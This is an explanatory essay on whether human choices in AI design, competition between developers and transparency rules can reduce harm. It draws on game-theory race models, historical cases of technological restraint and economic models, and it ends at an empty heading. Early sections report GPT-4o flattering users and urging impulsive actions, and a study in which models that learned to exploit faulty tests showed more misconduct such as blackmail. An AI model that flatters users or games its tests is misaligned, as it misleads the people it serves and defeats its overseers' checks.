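# Can human choices about how AI is built reduce harm, and would transparency rules help?

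## The claim, the objection and the terms

People decide what text an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot is trained on, which of its answers to reward, what tests it must pass before release and who may use it. These decisions shape the system's character, and many writers on AI policy conclude that the technology's effects on society are still open. Dhar's *AI’s development still depends on all of us* quotes a high-school student in Illinois who expressed this view as "It depends on us." *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the drive to build machines that outperform people was concentrating wealth and power, but that "We are not locked into this trajectory." *AI’s biggest secret* (Prospect, 2025), an essay for general readers, identifies four choices: whether to pursue machines as capable as people or tools for people to use, whether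 to automate existing tasks or create new ones, whether to build huge all-purpose models or specialised ones, and whether countries compete or cooperate. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) objects to the common description of AI as an agent because it draws attention away from the people who design and control AI.

Some people reject the claim because they believe in technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices hardly alter. A harder objection to answer comes from people who accept that engineers and executives make real choices. They point out that companies and states are competing to build the most capable systems, so whoever chooses caution may fall behind. Many people who think human choices can change AI's course also want companies to disclose more and systems to be easier to understand, but it is not obvious that either change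 would ease this competitive pressure.

### A chain with three links

The claim is hard to test when stated that broadly, so it helps to split it into three steps: people can change design decisions, those decisions change how a system behaves, and that behaviour changes the chance that somebody comes to harm. If any step doesn't hold for a particular system, the claim fails for that system.

All three links involve the same design decision, which is what to reward a model for in training. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training for chatbots, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the training process adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score for its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025)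 reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This is good evidence for the first link, at least for a company and its own product.

It is weaker evidence for the second, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and fresher data, and wrote only that each "may have played a part". A controlled comparison in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained copies of one language model on programming problems. Some copies were given faulty tests that a model could pass without solving the problem, and learned to exploit them, while others were given a repaired version. The exploiters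 scored worse on tests for unrelated misconduct, including scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. An explicit training instruction that exploiting the tests was acceptable prevented this spread, although the paper cites another group that got no benefit from the same method. But when the researchers tried to deliver the same message beforehand, in a large set of made-up documents, the model endorsed the message when asked, learned to exploit the tests, and became more misaligned than exploiters that had not been trained on the documents. Design decisions plainly change behaviour, but not always in the way designers intend, and OpenAI had not intended to build a flattering model either.

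The evidence on harm includes *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI replies across 11 leading models endorsed a user's actions 49% more often than human replies did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment measured opinions and intentions after a single conversation, and did not track how the quarrels ended. The harms that worry people most, such as mass-casualty weapons or a loss of control over AI, cannot be tested in this way, so for them the third link rests on argument.

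### Who does the choosing

The word "people" in the first link can mean, in order of scale, an individual engineer or user, a company, an industry, or governments acting together. Establishing the link at one of these levels does little to establish it at the next.

The GPT-4o episode shows how little influence one person's judgment can have. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against good test scores and favourable reactions from a trial group of users, and released the update anyway. Ordinary users had even less say, since each click had almost no effect on its own, though together the clicks probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI later reversed the update, but that fixed one company's product, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery was widespread in models from seven developers.

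One developer's choices can sometimes influence other developers and governments. In 2023 Anthropic, another frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), published a safety framework describing how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, puts the number of other adopters at 11. But Anthropic says it mainly spread the practice of writing and publishing a framework. In its original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but in 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It concluded that some safeguards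 may be beyond any single firm, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

Each step up from a single company to an industry, a country and the world adds decision-makers with their own costs and interests. A company can order its own engineers to slow down, but not a competitor's. An industry pact doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, and a national law generally applies only within that country.

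### If one developer slows down

Suppose a frontier developer delays a model by six months to work on safety. Customers, investors and researchers move to a rival that releases its model on schedule. The developer that waited loses the money and standing that let it do safety research or influence lawmakers, and the chance of harm stays the same or rises. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as the reason for Anthropic's change of course: if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

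An AI company has an obvious interest in believing this, and the same document concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. But the claim has some independent support. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies as better, trusted the models more and were more eager to use them again, so a developer that trained its models not to flatter could lose users to one that didn't.

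Every link of the chain may still hold for one company's product. The objection defeats only the step from that product to the world, and only while rivals are free to carry on. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, would remove the replacement. Anthropic recommends outside oversight of all the relevant frontier developers. It also promises that, given strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has contained catastrophic risk, it will match their safety measures and delay its own most capable models until it does.

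### Two games

Whether a conditional promise of that sort can work depends on the structure of the race, a contest in which arriving first is rewarded and being careful takes time. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, has two models of such a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives both from one set of payoffs. Two countries or companies each choose a careful pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AI that can stand in for people on most tasks gets a large prize, and the other gets a smaller one. Sides moving at the same pace have even chances, and a side that accelerates alone improves its odds. If either accelerates, both face a shared danger that lowers their payoffs.

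Take some made-up numbers: 10 for arriving first, 2 for arriving second, and a one-in-four chance of winning for a careful side against an accelerating one. Two careful sides can each expect 6. If the danger costs each side 1, the payoffs are these, with side 1's listed first:

| | Side 2 is careful | Side 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Side 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

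This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. Against a careful rival, accelerating brings 7 instead of 6; against an accelerating one, 5 instead of 3. So both accelerate, and both end up with 5. Now raise the cost of the danger to 3 and leave everything else alone:

| | Side 2 is careful | Side 2 accelerates |
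|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Side 1 accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The result is an assurance game (also called a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game), in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. A side facing a careful rival has no reason to defect, since it would get 5 instead of 6. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is still better than restraint, 3 against 1, so suspicion alone can produce a race that neither side wants. With these numbers, the game becomes an assurance game once the danger reduces a side's expected result by more than the 2 it gains in expected winnings by speeding up.

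For policy the difference is large. In a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides play only once, better information achieves nothing by itself: a side that knows for certain that its rival is being careful still gains by accelerating. Something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 on acceleration would turn the first table into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did, but somebody must have the power to impose it on both. (Where rivals meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can take the place of a penalty, and then each needs to know what the other is doing.)

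In the assurance game, a side has reason to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With the numbers in the second table, it should hold back if it puts that chance above two in three. If the harm from the danger were set at 10, a chance above one in five would be enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that an agreement between states could last even if the checks on it were far from perfect. In this game, a rule that lets rivals see each other's conduct could reduce harm directly, even if the public never read what it disclosed.

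Writers disagree about which table fits the real race. Katzke and Futerman argue for the assurance game, because any AI powerful enough to justify a race would also be dangerous enough to threaten the winner. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the answer depends on the probability of catastrophe, and that the game changes at 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a race in which one side starts ahead, and find a further case in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard sprints. (Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.) They also point out that states act on the danger they perceive. In the two tables above, a government that thinks the danger is small will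 accelerate, and so will a more worried rival that expects it to.

### Three meanings of transparency

People who ask for transparent AI may want different things. Disclosure is what a company tells the outside world, and a transparency requirement is a rule that a developer must disclose specified facts about a system or its own safety practices. Understandability concerns users, and an understandability requirement is a rule that a given audience must be able to grasp how a system works or why it gave a result. Learnable tools serve the same goal through a design that lets people come to understand them by using them. Interpretability is the study, by specialists, of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Dhar, for example, wants both compulsory public documentation of high-impact systems and lessons that teach people how algorithms shape their lives. A law could secure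 all of the documentation without improving the public's understanding.

The flattering chatbot shows that each of these things can exist without the others. Its maker could publish the whole training recipe, including the thumbs-up clicks, and a user in the middle of a quarrel still could not tell deserved support from flattery. Specialists might not know what inside the model produces the flattery either. A more secretive maker might publish nothing and instead add a button that retells the user's story from the other person's side and shows the new verdict. Anyone who pressed it a few times would see that the chatbot sides with whoever is talking, even though nobody had looked inside the model. Or the maker's researchers might trace the flattery to a particular pattern of activity in the network and keep the finding to themselves, which would be interpretability without the other two.

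Disclosure may not put users on their guard against flattery. Cheng and colleagues tested a very simple kind, telling some participants that advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. They found no significant difference in how far flattery swayed the two groups.

### Kinds of evidence

Historical cases in which societies banned, delayed or redirected a technology can prove that steering is possible, but nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise, and AI may differ from the precedents. Economic models can show which assumptions make racing rational and what a rule would do under those assumptions, but not whether they hold. Experiments that put people into small races reveal behaviour that the models exclude, but their stakes are nothing like those of a corporate or military contest. The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence about competition,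 although the companies themselves write much of the record of that conduct.

Evidence on transparency includes disclosure rules in other industries, which have years of measured results but mostly cover products simpler than a large AI model. AI disclosure laws are recent, so they provide more evidence about what companies publish than about the effects of publishing it. Studies of explanations can measure whether they help users make better decisions, usually on short tasks. Technical research on the insides of models shows what specialists can find out today, which limits what any law could usefully require a company to explain.

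## Arguments and historical cases on whether a technology's course can be chosen

### The determinist argument

The boldest recent statement of technological determinism comes from Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil reject the picture of humanity as a ship's captain who chooses a destination. They compare it to a stream running down into a valley: people can put barriers in the way, but the water gets to the valley floor in the end. Their argument has four steps:

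1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon invents it.
2. Societies that face the same problem tend to arrive at the same solution, because few solutions work well.
3. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. In the long run, AI that replaces workers will have such an advantage over AI that only helps them.

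They conclude that somebody will automate all human work, and that a company can only hasten this or wait for others to do it.

The first step of the essay's argument relies on simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of extracting aluminium with an electric current. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. According to the essay, AI follows the same pattern. By its estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

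These stories are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so their discoveries reveal little about what would happen under a rule that bound them both. Simultaneous discovery therefore supports the worry that a lone cautious developer achieves nothing, which is a much smaller claim than the one about civilisation. The sample is also biased, because a list of things invented twice cannot include things that nobody invented.

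The second step rests on similarities between societies that developed apart. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy, despite more than 10,000 years of separation. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago points out that they did not have carts. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Historians often attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC that nobody matched for well over a thousand years. A determinist can answer that every society gets the wheel eventually, but Drago objects that without a time limit this claim is unfalsifiable.

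Drago also accuses the company of preaching inevitability in order to recruit, and says that people who truly thought an outcome certain would not need to work for it. This objection is weaker. The essay does end with a job advertisement, but hiring is consistent with its claim that more workers would bring automation sooner.

### Competition as the driving force

Mexico did get carts, through conquest. That fits a more careful version of determinism developed by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to a saying among historians of technology, that an invention merely opens a door, by arguing that military and economic competition "forces us through".

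The mechanism is selection. When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the others have to copy that group or lose land, trade and people to it. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and leaders who see the danger coming will often adopt the technology before anyone attacks them. Dafoe thinks this also explains why scholars disagree about whether people can choose a technology's course. Selection works slowly and on whole societies, so researchers who compare centuries see steady trends, while those who watch engineers in one workshop see people arguing and choosing.

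Dafoe's main case is Japan. During their roughly 250-year rule, the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms and brought gunsmiths together under central control. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships, demonstrated their guns and said he would return within a year. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe overstates how fully Japan forgot the gun, since lords kept matchlocks in their armouries and farmers fired them at wild animals. Still, the shoguns, helped by Japan being an island, kept a large society from following Europe's technological path for two centuries.

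There is also statistical support from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which found that over two centuries, countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states and rivalry was stronger. If the pressure to adopt technology rises and falls with world politics, it isn't a fixed feature of technology. Dafoe accepts that military competition is weaker now than it used to be.

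Dafoe's mechanism, like the objection about a lone cautious developer, applies only while some capable rival is free to go ahead. Japan's choice failed because it did not bind the United States. On this account, the obstacle to steering a technology is the difficulty of reaching and enforcing an agreement, which can vary greatly between technologies.

### Whether, when, in what order and in what form

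Even if a technology is certain to arrive, its timing, its design and its place in the order of inventions may still be undecided. Separating these questions from whether it will arrive at all makes most of the dispute easier to follow.

The Mechanize argument about whether a technology arrives depends mostly on its third step. Barnett and colleagues admit that regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but add that coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and states built them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed in the nineteenth century, as did American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues grant that human cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

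Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to disprove, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up was never decisive. The objection is fair if they judge the advantage in hindsight, but not if they judge it by what decision-makers believed at the time, so the historical cases should be tested that way. Nuclear weapons are a more mixed example than the essay suggests, because governments did a lot to limit which countries have them, even though nobody prevented their development. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could build them. Some countries without them rely on an ally's arsenal for protection, and treaties and inspections have restrained others.

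The essay concedes that people may be able to delay a technology but treats this as a detail. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technological determinist, argues that timing matters enormously. It treats the end of the British Empire as inevitable, but notes that Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. It argues that faster automation would likewise leave society less time to prepare. Delay also harms people, and the same author wants self-driving cars sooner because they would save lives.

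How long a delay could last depends partly on the cost of computing. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the main ideas behind neural networks, the systems underlying modern AI, existed long before they were useful, because computing cost too much. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody will probably make the breakthrough. The breakthrough is therefore likely to come within a limited period. Once that period begins, a policy of keeping an idea unknown will struggle, but limiting access to very large amounts of computing might work better, at least until the cost falls again.

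The order in which inventions arrive looks more open to choice. People in AI policy use the term differential technological development for speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Drago's example is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power while they were too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, and now they can compete. This funding succeeded in redirecting energy technology without a ban.

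Dafoe supports the idea but doubts that it is easy. Someone has to identify two feasible paths at a point when knowing even one would be worth a lot of money. Then they have to predict where each path leads, including the later technologies it makes possible. That prediction was fairly easy for solar power, since everyone knew that electricity without smoke would be useful. It is harder to tell which AI research is protective. For example, a better method of finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

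The best evidence that people can choose a technology's course concerns the form it takes. Pinch and Bijker's *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, a 1984 paper that helped to found the social study of technology, uses the bicycle to argue that no design wins simply because it is best. Many rival machines were on sale in the 1870s and 1880s. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle fast and daring, while many women and older men found it dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call such differences in how groups see the same machine "interpretative flexibility". They call it "closure" when the groups stop arguing and one design becomes simply "the bicycle". The low machine with a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres had reached that point by about 1898.

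Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists didn't mind, and many people thought it ugly. It won them over because it was faster. Pinch and Bijker take this as proof that an object's meaning depends on the people around it. But the case supports Dafoe's view equally well, because riders adopted the tyre when those who had it were beating those who did not. Social factors determined which problem counted, and competition then determined which tyre riders used. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique, adds the economic and organisational structures that the original approach neglected. These structures matter for AI because the groups affected by a chatbot have very unequal influence over it.

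A technology's design can also have consequences that outlast the people who chose it. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) argued that machines and structures can embody power and authority. Its famous example is some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance. According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and so the poor and Black people who depended on buses to reach the beach. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, concluded that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". Winner's general point doesn't depend on the story, because a bridge too low for buses favours people with cars for as long as it stands, whatever its planner intended.

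*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) treats the chatbot as one design among several, and proposes systems that do not converse and AI built as modular infrastructure. Choosing among these designs resembles choosing a bicycle frame. A developer might choose an alternative to the chatbot with little competitive disadvantage, though the popularity of chatbots suggests there would be some.

Researchers disagree about whether AI can be steered towards helping workers rather than replacing them. Siddarth and colleagues favour AI that augments human creativity and cooperation. Barnett and colleagues respond with a thought experiment in which a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners, so buyers will prefer the robots. Drago replies that people threatened with replacement will pay a lot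 for tools that keep them employable, and argues that AI's weaknesses will keep such tools useful for a long time. But Drago also worries that this market could vanish once enough people have lost their jobs and can't pay. Both sides expect the pressure to replace workers to grow, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a lasting alternative first.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if people can alter a technology's form and timing, they still have to know what to alter. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, industries, habits and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

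Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930 because the existing ones, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, could poison people when a refrigerator leaked. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, so given what people knew then, they were the responsible choice. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By then, CFCs were in refrigerators, spray cans, air conditioners and foam all over the industrial world.

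In the book, Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that are easy to correct, keep options open, and look hard for early signs of error. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, making errors easy to undo can conflict with making them easy to find. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on the company's own servers. A developer that releases open weights, meaning a model's trained parameters, for anyone to run and study cannot recall them. But open weights let many more people look for faults early, when they would be easiest to correct in later models.

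The dilemma is less severe if society adopts a technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan extend this argument and reject two opposing views. The first, which they call "technological determinism", is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to its effects on society. They find this view among AI executives and among critics who think only about slowing AI down. The second treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants the technology to fit them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its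 effects.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years however quickly a computer finds a drug. They agree with the sceptic and ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. If they are right about the pace, there is more time to steer AI than the race between developers suggests, and hospitals, courts and regulators get many chances to influence how people use it. The argument is weaker for harms that need no institution's cooperation, such as a cyberattack by one person with a capable model. For such risks they recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that an attack does less damage.

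### Four attempts at restraint

Arguments about inevitability need testing against cases in which people tried to stop or limit something. These four differ in useful ways:

| | Incentive to proceed | Who had to agree | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol (1987)** | Moderate: profitable chemicals, replaceable at a cost | A few large producers first, then nearly every state | Yes, by sampling the air | Near-total phase-out |
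| **Asilomar meeting (1975)** | Strong for scientists, with commerce close behind | A fairly small research community | Partly, through funders and colleagues | A short pause, then work under safety rules |
| **Heritable gene editing** | Weak so far | Every country with the necessary laboratories | Often only if someone talks | Wide prohibition and one known breach |
| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | Disputed between the superpowers | Every military power | Hardly at all | American restraint, a huge secret Soviet programme |

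In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined. For many uses of CFCs, substitutes were not yet on the market when the protocol was signed. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely. The prospect of regulation helped create the substitutes that made the rule affordable, which weakens the determinist explanation that the phase-out happened because CFCs had substitutes.

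The treaty also changed each country's incentives. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out meant losing customers, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. A trade penalty like this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is the better choice. Cheating could also be detected, though not immediately. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. In 2019 other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The monitoring delay, the time between a party's change of course and others learning of it, was about six years. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

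In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that somebody might make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or insert genes from tumour viruses into them. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant-holders in 1976.

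This was a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma. The pause came early and caused little disruption, and the rules were later loosened as experiments showed less danger than people had feared. But nobody at Asilomar proposed giving up genetic engineering, so the meeting is evidence only about choosing when and how a technology develops. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, broke even these modest rules by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet approved. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work.

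Heritable gene editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with it until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the work. A third edited child was born later, and in 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison.

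More than 70 countries prohibit heritable genome editing, and nobody except He Jiankui has announced the birth of gene-edited children. The prohibitions may not be the only reason. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by screening embryos, and any advantage from "enhanced" children would take a generation to appear, as Barnett and colleagues say of cloning. People have therefore had little incentive to use the technique so far. That may be changing, since in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research it. There may also have been births that nobody announced. He Jiankui wanted fame, but a clinic that wanted only paying customers would have kept quiet.

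The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for anyone who puts faith in treaties. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and its advisers doubted the military value of germs. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, with no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, and within about two years had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists used recombinant DNA, the very technique whose accidents had worried the scientists at Asilomar, to try to make germs more dangerous. (The organisers of Asilomar had left weapons off the agenda.)

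In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant, but nobody could prove it without inspections. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The monitoring delay was more than fifteen years, compared with about six for CFC-11.

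Two details complicate this pessimistic reading. First, the United States did not restart its own offensive programme, even after Sverdlovsk gave it strong reason to suspect a Soviet one. A country that sees little value in a weapon can forgo it while a rival builds it, so competition does not always force countries to match each other's weapons. Second, Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that until he visited disused American facilities in 1991, he believed the Americans were cheating too. If others in Moscow believed the same, part of the Soviet programme grew out of a mistake that inspections could have corrected, although inspections would not have swayed officials who wanted the weapons anyway.

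### From these cases to AI

The cases refute the claim that humanity will develop the same things in the same way whatever anyone chooses. CFC production fell because governments agreed to cut it, and genetic engineering developed under rules that its own practitioners proposed. The cases are much weaker evidence against the third step of the determinist argument, because the people who gave something up in the successful cases did not believe they were surrendering an overwhelming advantage. The Soviet leadership apparently did see a large military advantage in biological weapons, and it violated the treaty banning them.

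That is bad news for restraint in AI, because many executives and officials do believe that leadership in AI would be decisive. If they came to share Katzke and Futerman's view that such systems would threaten the winner too, their incentives would be more like Nixon's. It is more encouraging that only a few companies can train the most capable models, much as a few firms once made most of the world's CFCs. AI development is harder to monitor than activities that air samples can detect, but easier to monitor than Biopreparat's secret work, because a large data centre is hard to hide but outsiders can't see what its computers are doing.

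We cannot estimate from these four cases how likely restraint is to work. They are too few to separate the effect of a weak incentive from the effect of good monitoring, since the two often came together, and AI is a general-purpose technology with far more uses than a refrigerant. The conclusion also depends on which cases are chosen. People who favour restraint remember Montreal and Asilomar, while people who think it hopeless remember nuclear weapons and encryption. A different selection could have included the Hague declaration of 1899 against shells filled with poison gas, which did not prevent gas warfare in 1915. Other cases of restraint are hardly recorded, because laboratories seldom write papers about dangerous projects they quietly drop. To estimate how often restraint works, somebody would have to list every serious attempt before looking at the results and decide what counts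 as success. Asilomar succeeded if the aim was to start the research carefully but failed if the aim was to stop it, and people who invoke it for AI do not always say which they want.

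## Economic models of competition between AI developers

Economists can use models to study a race without waiting for more historical cases. They write down what each competitor wants and how its choices affect the danger, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own.

### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

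A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* represents how much skill matters. When *µ* is large, capabilities vary so widely that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

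In the simplest version nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

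*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and if that comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

For two teams with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and therefore a 50% chance of disaster. Both teams would prefer to stay at total safety, where each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time instead of 50%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. Its rival then has a reason to lower its safety too. They stop when both reach 0.5, where each team's expected payoff is only 0.25, because a team that moved alone to 0.4 or 0.6 would be slightly worse off.

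Halving the enmity or doubling *µ* in this example restores total safety. Adding two more teams raises the chance of disaster to 75%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, merging teams, and favouring lines of research in which taking more risks adds little speed.

In this model, taking more time only makes a team more likely to lose. Neither the team nor anyone else learns anything from the delay, so the model is of little use for judging what a pause or a speed limit would achieve.

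### Speed, knowledge and danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between AI developers over time. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Safety research gets 5% of compute, and each developer chooses a fixed share for capability research for the whole period.

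Capability rises faster when a developer uses more compute for research and when its models are good enough to help. If the developer uses 50% of its compute for research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half takes 3. Halving the research share delays the finish by only four months, because compute doubles every six months and the developer reaches each later stage with more chips than it would otherwise have had.

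Meanwhile safety knowledge builds up with the calendar. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*),

where *F* is capability, speed is how fast *F* is rising, *S* is safety knowledge and *e* is now the mathematical constant. The term *h* is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which mounts up month by month. The term *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Knowledge shrinks both.

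Delay therefore means that developers know more when they reach each level of capability, but also that they are exposed to the danger of that level for more months. In the baseline, the extra knowledge matters more. If Gan removes the learning from the model, waiting only adds danger, and even developers acting together would not slow down. The results that follow therefore depend on the assumption that safety research makes steady progress.

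### Why each developer goes too fast

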